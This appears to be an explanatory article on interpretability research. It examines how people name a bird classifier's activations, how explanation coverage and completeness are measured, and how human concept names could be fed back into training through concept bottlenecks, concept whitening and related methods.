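# Retraining neural networks on human names for their activations to make more of their decisions explainable

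## What does it mean to name a network's activations, and how is explanation coverage measured?

A neural network that classifies images doesn't give reasons for its answers. One way to supply reasons is to find the part of a picture that makes each unit inside the network respond, and give that part a name such as "eye" or "closed wing". People can name some of a network's responses but not others, so explanations built from the names have gaps. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues at Oregon State University (2018) suggested closing these gaps by bootstrapping, which means retraining the network with the names people have already given as a training signal. If this works, people can name more of the retrained network's responses than of the original's.

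### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class it can choose from, such as 200 species of bird. Its answer is the class with the highest score. It computes the scores from the pixels through layers of small computing units. A typical unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that picture. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. These labels name only the species, such as "albatross" or "mallard", and not features such as eyes or wings, so nobody knows in advance what the units in between will respond to.

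The next-to-last layer is convenient to examine because the network computes each class score directly from it, as a weighted sum of its activations. Each term in the sum is one activation's contribution, and a positive term is evidence for the class. The difficulty is the number of activations, which was 4,096 in the bird classifier that Hamidi-Haines and colleagues studied. They therefore attached a small extra module for each class and trained it to reproduce the network's score for that class from only five summary units, called X-features.

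Explaining most decisions takes fewer than five X-features. The explanation uses only the significant activations, which are the smallest set that supplies at least 90% of the positive evidence for a class. Suppose the X-features contribute 6, 3, 0.7, 0.3 and −1 to the score for "albatross". The positive contributions add up to 10 and the two largest supply 9, so those two are the significant activations. The explanation omits the other three. Under this definition, evidence against a class, such as the −1, never gets a name.

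Two kinds of picture help people interpret a network. An activation map marks the part of the input responsible for one activation. An attribution map scores every part of the input for its effect on the network's output. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method in which the scores of all the pixels add up to the output. For a photograph of an albatross, one activation map might be bright at the eye and another at the wing, while a single attribution map might cover both.

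### Attaching a name

In the Oregon State procedure, an annotator sees the significant activation maps from many pictures of one class together, groups the maps that seem to mark the same thing, and types a name for each group. The annotator can also leave a map out. The explanation of a decision is the list of names of its significant activations, such as "eye, other", where "other" stands for any unnamed activations.

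Each name here applies to one activation on one picture, so the same X-feature can be "eye" in one photograph and "wing" in the next. Other researchers give a unit a single name for all pictures, which is a stronger claim and harder to support. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) looked for labels for 64 units and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of pictures of the labelled thing activated the unit. Half of the units met this criterion. But the unit labelled "field" responded to 94% of pictures of fields and also to 75% of other pictures, so its name describes only a small part of what it does.

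People can also name combinations of units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) first searched for directions in a layer, which are patterns of activation across many units, and then named each one by comparing where it responded with pictures that people had marked up. It also distinguished detecting a concept from using it, a difference that a name tends to obscure. A detector can show where the sky is in a picture, but finding out whether the rest of the network uses the sky requires changing the amount of "sky" in the layer and watching the output.

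*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a pair consisting of something the model computes with and a description that a person can read. The description can be wrong or incomplete even when the first part is real.

### Three counts from one set of names

Explanation coverage is the share of a network's activations, decisions or output that named concepts account for. The figure depends heavily on which of these an author means.

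The same network and annotator can produce three different figures, depending on what is measured. In an example with ten images and two significant activations per image, an annotator names 14 of the 20 activations, or 70%. Both activations have names in five images, one does in four, and neither does in the last. Partial coverage, the share of decisions with at least one named activation, is 90%. Complete coverage, the share of decisions in which every significant activation has a name, is 50%.

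The counts also depend on how many significant activations a decision has. If each activation had a 70% chance of getting a name, independently of the others, all the counts would be 70% for decisions with one significant activation. With two, complete coverage would be 49% and partial coverage 91%. With three, the figures would be 34% and 97%. Retraining could therefore raise complete coverage just by reducing the number of significant activations per decision, even if people were no better at naming any of them.

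All three counts are the same however much evidence each named activation supplies. Suppose that in each of the ten images one activation supplies 80% of the positive evidence and the other 20%. With the same 14 names in total, named concepts account for an average of 82% of the positive evidence if the stronger activation is the named one in the four half-named images, and 58% if the weaker one is.

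This last measure, the share of the output that named concepts account for, has a history beyond the Oregon State proposal. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method from the same year, splits the weights for a class into named concept directions plus a remainder. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how the class score then splits in the same way, into one contribution per concept and a remainder that no concept explains.

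The named concepts' share of an output can exceed 100% when contributions have opposite signs. If named concepts contribute +12 to a score of 10 and the residue contributes −2, dividing 12 by 10 gives a share of 120%. Using absolute values instead gives 12 out of 14, or 86%. Madsen and colleagues also use absolute values, and they call a language model interpretable only if concepts account for a minimum share of its prediction, though they count concepts that have no name.

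### Can the concepts alone recover the predictions?

A different approach is to throw away everything except the concepts and see how well the network still performs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a completeness score. They compute how strongly each part of an input matches each concept, then train a small network to rebuild the original layer's activations from those concept scores. The rebuilt activations go through the remaining layers of the original network, which stay as they were. The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with the full network's:

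completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 0 means that predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they are as accurate as the whole network's. On film reviews, which the network sorted into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97. Since guessing is 50% accurate, the four concepts alone gave about 89% accuracy.

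The completeness score can be 0 even when most features have names. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that takes independent yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent, and outputs whether an odd number of them is present. If nine of ten such features have names, the completeness score is still 0, because someone who knows those nine has only a 50% chance of getting the output right.

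A high score does not guarantee that the concepts mean anything to people. Yeh and colleagues note that a very high score from concepts that make no sense to a human reader may mean that the network decides on grounds that are hard to explain. The score also compares accuracies rather than individual answers. Two classifiers can both be right on 90% of pictures and go wrong on different ones, so even a score of 1 does not guarantee that the concepts reproduce the network's own decisions.

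*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the outputs themselves and distinguishes two properties that are both called completeness. Model completeness means that some function of the concepts can recover the output. Attribution completeness means that the contributions credited to the individual concepts, plus a fixed baseline, add up to the output.

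The odd-number model shows how the two can differ, this time with just two features. Knowing both features fixes the output exactly, so model completeness is perfect. Suppose each feature's contribution is the output when it is present minus the output when it is absent. When both are present, the output is 0, and removing either would make it 1, so each contributes −1. The contributions sum to −2, but the output is 0. Kůr and colleagues prove that this mismatch disappears when the step from concepts to output is a weighted sum plus a constant. The contributions then add up exactly to the output rebuilt from the concepts, and the only error left is the difference between that output and the original network's. This is a good reason for the X-feature module's weighted-sum form, but its explanations still describe the network only as well as the module copies the network's scores.

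### Plausible, faithful, and actually different

Explanations can score well on all of the measures so far and still mislead. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output. A project that retrains networks also has to check whether retraining has changed how the network responds to its inputs.

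A classifier might be trained on animal photographs in which many of the horse pictures, and no others, have a photographer's mark in the corner. The mark is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of the intended task. If we assume for simplicity that the network uses either the mark or the horse, we can find out which by removing the mark from a picture and checking whether the prediction changes. The attribution map may or may not match the result.

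| The map highlights | Cutting out the mark | Plausible? | Faithful? | The network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the corner mark | destroys the "horse" answer | no | yes | the mark |
| the horse | destroys the "horse" answer | yes | no | the mark |
| the horse | changes almost nothing | yes | yes | the horse |
| the corner mark | changes almost nothing | no | no | the horse |

The dangerous row is the one where the map highlights the horse but the classifier's answer depends on the mark. A person checking the map would approve the classifier, which would then fail on unmarked horses. Retraining that moved a network from the top row to this one would make the explanation look better but less accurate, without changing the network's behaviour.

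Real classifiers fall into several of these rows. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that about a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used collection of nearly 10,000 images carried a source tag that had gone unnoticed. For an older type of classifier that was not a deep network, the map highlighted the tag in the lower left corner. Editing the images confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the decision from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained for the same task had a map centred on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its decision.

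The case in the table's bottom row does occur in practice. In *Feature salience* (2026), watermarks stood out in the maps from all five attribution methods tested, even for models trained on pictures without watermarks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, likewise found that attribution methods can indicate that a model relies on a spurious cue when it does not. A feature that stands out on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it until someone removes the feature and checks whether the output changes.

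Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting does not reflect how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

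Annotators' names are plausible from the start, because people name the maps that make sense to them. They leave out maps that fall on the edge of the picture or on a patch of background, which is where a shortcut might be. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues treat such unnamed activations as possible warning signs about the classifier. A training method that removed them from the maps would raise coverage even if the network still used the background.

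Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, saw something similar in networks trained on images with a coloured patch in the corner. Before guidance, a map could be highly faithful because it marked the patch. Training with outlines of the intended object made one network rely less on the patch, but it appeared to shift the maps towards the object more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

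## How much of a network could people name before any retraining?

In the 2018 study that contains their proposal, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also measured a baseline for explanation coverage, without any retraining. Five people named what a bird classifier responded to in 691 photographs of 12 species. They could name most of the significant activations, but most of them named all the significant activations in fewer than half of the decisions.

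### From 4,096 activations to five X-features

The same group at Oregon State built the module that produces the X-features, described in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017). The module is a small network that takes the 4,096 activations of a late layer, passes them through layers of 800 and 100 units, and outputs five X-features for one of the 200 bird species. Training adjusts only the module, so the original classifier keeps its weights.

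Leaving aside some terms that keep the module's weights small, training minimises this total:

error in the class score + β × error in rebuilding the 4,096 activations + η × overlap between X-features

The constants β and η set how much each part counts. Penalizing error in the class score keeps the module faithful to the original network. But a single X-feature equal to the score would eliminate that error and explain nothing, so the module must also rebuild original activations from its five X-features, which a copy of the score alone can't do well.

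Rebuilding all 4,096 activations would fill the X-features with information irrelevant to the species. Qi and colleagues avoided this with a penalty of log(1 + q·r²) for each original activation, where r² is the average squared error in rebuilding it and q is a constant. With q = 1, the penalty rises by 0.69 when r² grows from 0 to 1, but by only 0.01 when r² grows from 100 to 101. The penalty therefore favors rebuilding some activations accurately and leaving large errors in the rest, which is the kind of sparsity the module aims for. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues describe sparsity differently, as having few X-features active in each picture, but the 2017 formula doesn't limit that number directly.

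The overlap term is meant to make different X-features capture different things, a goal called orthogonality. It is largest when the values of two X-features are proportional across the training pictures, because one of them is then redundant.

When Qi and colleagues replaced the network's score with the module's estimate from five X-features, the predicted species stayed the same for 99.99% of test pictures, and adding more X-features brought no improvement. Selecting existing units worked much worse. With 232 of the 4,096 units per class, the estimated score was off by about 1.0 on average, compared with 0.17 for the five X-features, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 50. Each X-feature blends many units, so naming one doesn't name any single unit in the original network.

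Qi and colleagues also checked whether the activation maps mark the parts of a picture that the classifier needs. In pictures of 30 species, they kept only the regions that the five maps highlighted, filled in the rest artificially, and gave the result to the original network. Its accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%. With the regions from a single map of the whole class score, it fell to 67%. Some of that difference may arise because five maps cover more of the picture than one. The test also uses the five maps together, so it can't confirm that any one of them is right.

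### The naming task

For the naming study, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used 12 of the 200 species, including the Laysan albatross, the mallard and three kinds of tern. The modules were as accurate as the original network on all of these species except the green jay, for which accuracy rose from 94.7% to 96.5%. The photographs had 1,502 significant activations, or about 2.2 per photograph.

The interface doesn't sort a species' maps by X-feature, so annotators can't just copy the module's own divisions. They can merge groups or move maps between them, and they don't have to choose names from a fixed list. The design follows earlier research in which people labelled pictures faster and more consistently when they saw many at once. Annotators only had to describe what the maps had in common and didn't need to know the species. The researchers asked them not to create groups for just one or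 two pictures, and deleted the few such groups that appeared anyway.

The pictures may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Qi and colleagues trained each module on 50 photographs of its species and held back only eight to ten. The naming study used 44 to 60 photographs per species. If it used the same modules, they had already been trained on most of its "test set", and the maps could be less tidy on new photographs.

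### What the names covered

For most species, annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the significant activations unnamed, but most decisions had at least one named activation. For one annotator, the share of decisions with none was 10% for the albatross, 9% for the green jay, 5% for the crested auklet and 2% for the black-capped vireo.

Complete coverage was below 50% for most annotators. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest this was because one activation dominated most decisions and the others seemed too weak to produce a recognisable map. Gaps scattered at random could also produce a figure that low. If their explanation is right, the names may account for more of the evidence than the count of activations suggests, but the study doesn't report coverage weighted by evidence.

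Summaries based on these names can look more complete than they are. For the vireo, "eye" was the only name in 88% of one annotator's explanations, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the network used only the eye area in those pictures. Their own counts make this doubtful, because the 51 vireo photographs had 81 significant activations but this annotator's explanations contain only 51 names. The other 30 activations either had no name or showed a part that the explanation already listed. If an activation had no name, the network used something that the summary leaves out.

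More annotators would not have named all the remaining activations. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues counted an activation as named if any of the five people had named it, coverage was only slightly higher than for a typical individual, because the activations one person couldn't name were mostly ones the others couldn't name either. This is the study's best evidence for trying something other than more labelling, such as changing the network.

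### Why some maps had no name

Many of the leftover maps fell on the border or background and looked like noise. Others made sense to the annotator but were too rare to form a group. More photographs might let these rare maps form groups without any retraining, because a part that shows up twice in 60 pictures might show up 20 times in 600.

The greater worry about the maps that looked like noise is that they may have been warnings about the classifier. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes a later case, in which the group trained a network to recognise COVID-19 from more than 10,000 chest X-rays. A newer mapping method sometimes highlighted printed characters on the image instead of the patient's chest. The researchers confirmed that the network classified some patients as having COVID-19 from a printed character alone. Removing the characters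 from the data significantly improved performance on new images. An annotator looking for parts of the chest might well have discarded those maps as noise, and retraining that merely made them disappear would have hidden the fault.

Sometimes, though, the map itself is wrong. The naming study made its maps with excitation backpropagation, a method that Li says "was not always reliable". Methods of this type tend to highlight sharp outlines and other conspicuous areas, whether or not the classifier depends on them. A bird's eye is also conspicuous, so this flaw affects named maps as much as unnamed ones. An annotator could confidently label a map "eye" when it is bright there because of the contrast around the eye, even if the network makes little use of the eye to recognise the species.

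Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest that even partial explanations can help build trust in a classifier. But Li later reported that in many of the group's user studies, simple maps increased people's trust in a network without helping them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

### Do names line up with X-features?

Retraining would be simpler if each name corresponded to one X-feature, because the name could then serve directly as that X-feature's label. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues tested for this correspondence with two measures of purity: how far the activations under a single name come from a single X-feature, and how far the activations of a single X-feature share a single name.

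Suppose an annotator names ten activations. Six come from X-feature 1, four named "eye" and two named "beak". The other four come from X-feature 2, three named "wing" and one named "eye". The purity of the names is the share of activations that come from the main X-feature for their name. Four "eye", two "beak" and three "wing" activations do, so the purity is 0.9. The purity of the X-features is the share of activations that have the main name for their X-feature. Four "eye" and three "wing" activations do, so the purity is 0.7.

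The table gives the average over the five annotators for each species, along with the number of significant activations per photograph.

| Species | Significant activations per photograph | Purity of names | Purity of X-features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern fulmar | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Black-capped vireo | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Laysan albatross | 1.97 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Red-winged blackbird | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
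| Green-tailed towhee | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Elegant tern | 2.07 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Black tern | 2.08 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Mallard | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Crested auklet | 2.45 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Brewer blackbird | 2.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Common tern | 2.83 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Green jay | 2.93 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The averages over the 12 species are 0.71 for names and 0.57 for X-features. (Hamidi-Haines and colleagues report somewhat lower averages for each annotator, apparently because they divided by 13 instead of 12.) An X-feature was more likely to have several names than a name was to apply to several X-features. In the common tern, only 37% of named activations had the main name for their X-feature.

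Some of the high figures are due more to arithmetic than to a good match. The fulmar's 60 photographs have only 73 significant activations. If the same X-feature is significant in all 60, it supplies 82% of the activations. If annotators also name its maps about as often as the others, the purity of the names will be around 0.82 or higher however the annotators group the maps. The fulmar's 0.90 is therefore much weaker evidence of a good match than it looks.

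Li explains why an X-feature can have several meanings. Suppose three pictures of a species show one distinctive mark, three others show a different mark, and either mark is enough to identify the species. A single X-feature that responds to whichever mark is present will reproduce the class score perfectly, and it doesn't overlap with any other X-feature. None of the three training aims rewards the module for separating the marks. This happened with the downy woodpecker, where one X-feature focused on the red spot on the male's head but on a different area in females, which have no red spot.

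The group also couldn't find an automatic measure of whether an X-feature stands for one thing as people understand it. According to Li, this led to interactive naming, since people could supply the groupings that the training formula couldn't. The low purity of the X-features is therefore a reason to use human input, but it also complicates retraining. A retrained module would have to split existing X-features, because attaching a word to each one would mix different meanings.

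### Do different people give the same names?

Names are a poor training signal if they vary between annotators. The five people largely agreed on which activations to name. To compare two annotators, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues divided the number of activations that both had named by the number that at least one had named. The average was 0.79, well above the 0.54 or so expected if each person had named a random 70% of the activations. The most common outcome was that all five named an activation, and the next most common was that none did.

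They also compared the groups themselves. Strict matching pairs each group from one annotator with at most one group from the other. Looser matching also lets one annotator's group match several smaller groups from the other. The score is the share of activations that both annotators named that fall within matched groups.

In one example from the 2019 workshop version by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, two annotators had 56 named activations in common. Strict matching paired "wing" with "open wing" (23 activations), "eye" with "eye" (12) and "beak" with "nose" (7), which covered 42 of the 56, or 75%. Looser matching also let one annotator's "eye" match the other's "head" and "head & wing". These matches and a few smaller ones raised the total to 54, or 96%. Across all species and pairs of annotators, the averages were 78% for strict matching and 91% for looser matching. These scores are not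 corrected for chance, so two people who each sort most activations into a couple of large groups will match fairly well whatever they had in mind.

The names themselves agreed less often. The two names meant the same thing in 57% of cases among strictly matched groups and 53% among more loosely matched ones, weighted by the number of shared activations. This count is generous, since it treats "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. Under strict matching, agreement ranged from 98% for the red-winged blackbird to 30% for the green-tailed towhee. Also counting pairs in which one name is broader than the other, such as "wing" and "open wing", raises the overall figures to 98% and 97%. That test is easy to pass, because a name such as "wing and eye" is compatible with both "wing" and "eye". A few matches still failed it, such as "tail" with "wing", as did vague names like "multiple parts captured".

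This suggests that retraining on the groups would be safer than retraining on the words. If a network were trained on several people's labels as written, it would be given "eye" and "head" as different answers for the same map. Training it to treat grouped maps alike would avoid some of that conflict, though someone would still have to choose how fine the groups should be.

Five annotators and 12 species are enough to show that people can name a large part of this classifier's activity and that they tend to leave the same parts unnamed, but not how much the figures would vary in a wider population. The ten pairs of annotators are not independent comparisons, because each person appears in four of them. The 12 species are 6% of those the network classifies, and birds are a favourable subject because people already have words for their parts. Qi and colleagues also applied the module to photographs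 of rooms, where one of the X-features for "bedroom" seemed to respond to rectangles in general. The module was also less faithful there, changing about 5% of the network's answers. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues call for studies on data with a greater variety of visual concepts.

### The proposal and what became of it

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues bring up retraining three times in their 2018 paper, each time with a different target. In the introduction, they write that if people can't explain many of the examples, the X-features may not fit human concepts and "will have to be retrained from human data". After the coverage results, they suggest building on partial coverage by "incorporating the annotations into retrained DNNs", that is, into the deep neural networks themselves. In the closing section, they say they are interested in "interactively training the system based on named concepts",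 which might leave fewer activations that people can't name.

Retraining only the X-feature module would change the explanations but not the original classifier's decisions, while retraining the classifier could change the decisions too, for better or worse. The paper doesn't specify which to retrain. It contains no algorithm for turning names into a training signal and no experiment with a retrained network.

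The proposal also departed from the principle behind the module. Qi and colleagues had deliberately trained it without human concepts, so that it could work in fields where people have no expert knowledge, and wanted people to name the X-features afterwards. Li defended the same choice in 2021, adding that people and machines may reach conclusions in different ways, so human reasoning could be a misleading guide to a network's. This is a fairly strong objection to retraining on names, which would push the network's internal features towards categories people already have.

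The group's next study of naming, *User-Guided Global Explanations for Deep Image Recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021), tested the interface on two recognition tasks. The aim was to summarise how often a network uses each combination of named concepts across a whole set of pictures. According to the abstract, participants produced a small number of concepts that were sufficient for explanation, and different participants agreed to a significant extent. The abstract describes no retraining. Li's account of the same year recommends work on causal guarantees, on keeping altered images realistic, and on explanations that compare a picture with pictures from other classes, but it does not list retraining on names as a future direction.

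No one appears to have published results from retraining the module or the classifier on names from this interface and then asking people to name the activations again.

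## How can human names be put back into training?

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues gave no procedure for training on the names, so the following loop is a reconstruction. It combines their naming interface with training methods other groups have published since.

1. Train a classifier and its X-feature module in the ordinary way.
2. Show people the significant activation maps for a set of photographs.
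3. Collect the groups they form and the names they type.
4. Turn the names into targets, which are values that training will push part of the system towards.
5. Retrain, counting errors on the targets as well as errors on the species.
6. Work out the significant activations again and show people the new maps.
7. Check whether the old names still fit.
8. Ask for names for the rest, and return to step 4.

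The 2018 study carried out steps 1 to 3. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also covers retraining. Its method extracts concepts from a trained network, uses a vision-language model instead of human annotators to name and annotate them, and trains a new model on the result.

### Retraining the module or the network

Step 5 doesn't specify what to retrain. One option is to keep the original network's weights fixed and add the error in the names as a fourth loss term, alongside the three that Qi and colleagues used to train the X-feature module. This changes only the description of the classifier, which still gives the same answers, including its mistakes, and still relies on any shortcut it had learned.

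The new description could be wrong even if the module reproduces every score. Suppose a photograph's score is 10. One module attributes 9 points to "eye" and 1 to an unnamed X-feature, while another attributes 5 to "eye" and 5 to "wing". If eyes and wings always appear together in the photographs, both modules can fit the scores equally well. The module has its own layers, so it could learn to detect wings from the network's 4,096 activations even if the network's score hardly depends on wings. Altering the wing in a photograph would show how much the original score depends on it, but the naming error doesn't measure that dependence.

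The module also can't recover what the network has discarded. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary classifier on the same 200 bird species, then tried to read 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from weighted sums of its activations. These readings were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for networks that had the attributes as training targets. The F1 scores, which give no credit for correctly reporting that an attribute is absent, were 0.77 and 0.92 respectively.

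The other option is to retrain the network itself, which can make it represent things it previously ignored, but also changes the network being explained. A hospital that wants to know why its current classifier made a diagnosis learns little from names that fit a retrained one. If the hospital is willing to switch to the retrained classifier, the names are useful, but it needs to measure accuracy again and fit a new X-feature module.

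### A loss for the named activations

Most ways of retraining on human input minimise a total of this form, which Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, give for training with marked regions:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss measures errors in the network's answers, which here are species. The explanation loss measures disagreement with the annotations, and the constant λ sets how much that disagreement counts. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

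The explanation loss could come from a small added classifier that takes each activation as input and gives a probability to every name in use. For an activation that a person named "eye", the loss is −log of the probability given to "eye", which is 0.11 if the probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The explanation loss is the average over all named activations.

Unnamed activations should be left out of this average. An annotator may have left a clear wing unnamed because only two photographs showed it in that position, and treating it as "not a wing" would train the network on a false label. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) drops the terms for missing labels from the loss, and *Concept frustration* (2026) calculates its concept loss from known concepts only.

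Park tested the effect of missing labels by deleting some of the 112 attribute labels on the bird photographs. The model identified the species in 72.4% of test pictures with all the labels, 70.9% with 30% of them missing, 70.8% with half missing and 65.6% with 70% missing. The small drop at 30% is encouraging for a naming project that leaves 30% of activations unnamed, but Park deleted labels at random, whereas the annotators in the naming study mostly left the same maps unnamed. A network could therefore match every name it received and still respond to the background in the cases nobody could name.

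### Sending the prediction through the names

A concept bottleneck gives names a larger role. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of a network so that it has exactly one unit per concept, train each unit to match its concept, and compute the answer from those units alone. They compare three ways of doing this:

- Independent training fits the two halves separately. One half learns to predict concepts from pictures, and the other learns to predict species from the human concept labels.
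- Sequential training fits the concept half first, then trains the species half on the concepts it predicts, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both halves at once with the total loss above, so the units can drift from their labels if that improves the answers.

On the bird photographs, the independent and sequential versions got the species wrong about 24% of the time. Joint training reduced this to 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, the sequential and joint versions had slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network. Radiologists already use those concepts to assign the grade, which probably helped.

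The names from the 2018 interface would make a poor bottleneck. Almost every bird has eyes and wings, so a unit that recorded only whether an eye was present would not help to tell an albatross from a mallard. Koh and colleagues' attributes help to separate species because some birds have black wings and others don't. Annotators would need to type more specific names, such as "dark patch around the eye". The alternative is to let the "eye" unit take many values, but this risks leakage, where the value carries information that the name doesn't cover.

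A bottleneck also leaves out anything people couldn't name. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a side channel, a direct path from the picture to the answer that bypasses the concepts. This could preserve accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. But changing the "black wing" unit would no longer show cleanly what black wings contribute to the answer, because the side channel may carry the same information.

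### Turning a layer's axes towards the names

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give named concepts their own axes in a layer and keep the unnamed information. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values to an average of 0 and a standard spread. Concept whitening replaces one such step with one that also removes the correlations between units, then rotates the layer's axes to align one with each named concept.

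In a layer with two units, pictures of wings might have average activations of 0.6 and 0.8 after whitening. Rotating the axes can change these to 1.0 and 0, so that the first unit stands for "wing". With several concepts, the method looks for the rotation that maximizes the sum of each concept's average activation along its own axis. The axes must stay at right angles, so two concepts can't share one.

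Most training steps improve the classifier's answers with the rotation held fixed, and every twentieth step also adjusts the rotation using example pictures of the concepts. These pictures can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes, but took their concept examples from another dataset by cropping out labelled objects such as beds and people. In a naming project, the parts of photographs highlighted by maps called "eye" could perhaps serve as examples of that concept.

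Chen and colleagues started from trained networks and needed only one more pass through the training pictures. With three concepts at a time, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in all four types of network they tested. One reason it can stay so high is that the rest of the network still receives every unit's output. If a layer has 100 units and three have names, the other 97 also feed into the answer, and nothing forces the network to rely on the named ones.

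An axis can also fail to match its name. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to the second layer of a network, the pictures that most activated the "airplane" axis were generally of white or grey objects on a blue background. They reasonably treat this as a discovery about how the network builds up the concept, but someone who saw only the word "airplane" in an explanation would be misled.

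### Penalising the attribution map

The explanation loss can also compare an attribution map with a region mask, in which a person has marked the part of the picture that should matter. Suppose a photograph of a bird is divided into four parts, and the mask gives 1 to the bird's head and 0 to the other three. If the attribution map gives 0.3 to the head, 0.5 to the background and 0.1 to each of the other two parts, the squared differences from the mask add up to 0.76. If retraining changes the map to 0.7 for the head and 0.1 for each of the other parts, the total falls to 0.12. Published versions of this loss differ in which map they use and whether they penalise attention to the wrong parts or reward attention to the right ones.

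This approach needs a second round of annotation because names alone don't provide the masks. A person who types "eye" under an activation map hasn't outlined the eye, and using the highlighted area as the mask would mostly train the network to keep doing what it already does.

Tao and Shokri give two reasons why such penalties often fail to improve accuracy. The maps can misrepresent what the network uses, and the two losses can pull the weights in opposite directions. If the task loss would raise a weight by 0.3 and the penalty would lower it by 0.3, the weight doesn't change. Their method therefore alternates between the two goals. It first updates the whole network on the labels, then blanks out everything outside the marked region and adjusts one added layer so that the features from the full picture resemble those from the blanked-out one.

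### Spreading a few names to many pictures

People can name activations in a few hundred photographs, but a training set may contain many thousands. Semi-supervised methods use the labelled examples to guess labels for the rest. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) used this approach to train concept bottlenecks with concept labels for only a small part of the data.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a version for medical scans in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*. For each unlabelled scan, it finds the labelled scans with the most similar features and averages their concept labels, weighting each in proportion to 1 divided by its distance from the unlabelled scan. If three labelled scans are at distances 1, 2 and 4, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the two nearest show a concept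 and the third doesn't, the unlabelled scan gets a label of 6/7, or about 0.86, for that concept.

The training loss has separate terms for the diagnosis, the human concept labels and the spread labels. On ultrasound scans of a pregnancy complication, Yang and colleagues gave the spread labels a tenth of the weight of the human ones. With concept labels on 10% of the scans, their model got 81.6% of concepts right, compared with 84.9% when every scan had labels. The 2024 method got 73.8%, below the 77.5% of a plain concept bottleneck with the same share of labels, so spreading labels does not always improve accuracy.

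These accuracies make the concepts look more reliable than they are, because a model that always answers "absent" is usually right about a rare concept. Yang and colleagues also report how often the model scores a concept higher on an image that has it than on one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. With 10% of the labels, the model reached 64.4% on the ultrasound scans and only 54.6% on photographs of skin conditions, even though its concept accuracy on those photographs was 88.3%.

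This weighting works poorly for activation maps that resemble nothing in the named set, because it depends only on the neighbours' relative distances. Neighbours at distances 100, 200 and 400 get the same weights as neighbours at 1, 2 and 4, so such a map still receives a label of 0.86. Many of the maps that people left unnamed looked like noise, and the formula would name them anyway. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), which applies semi-supervised training to language models, notes that wrong guesses can mislead a model and that the errors then accumulate. A common remedy is to keep only guesses above a confidence threshold. In a naming project, people could also review the guesses.

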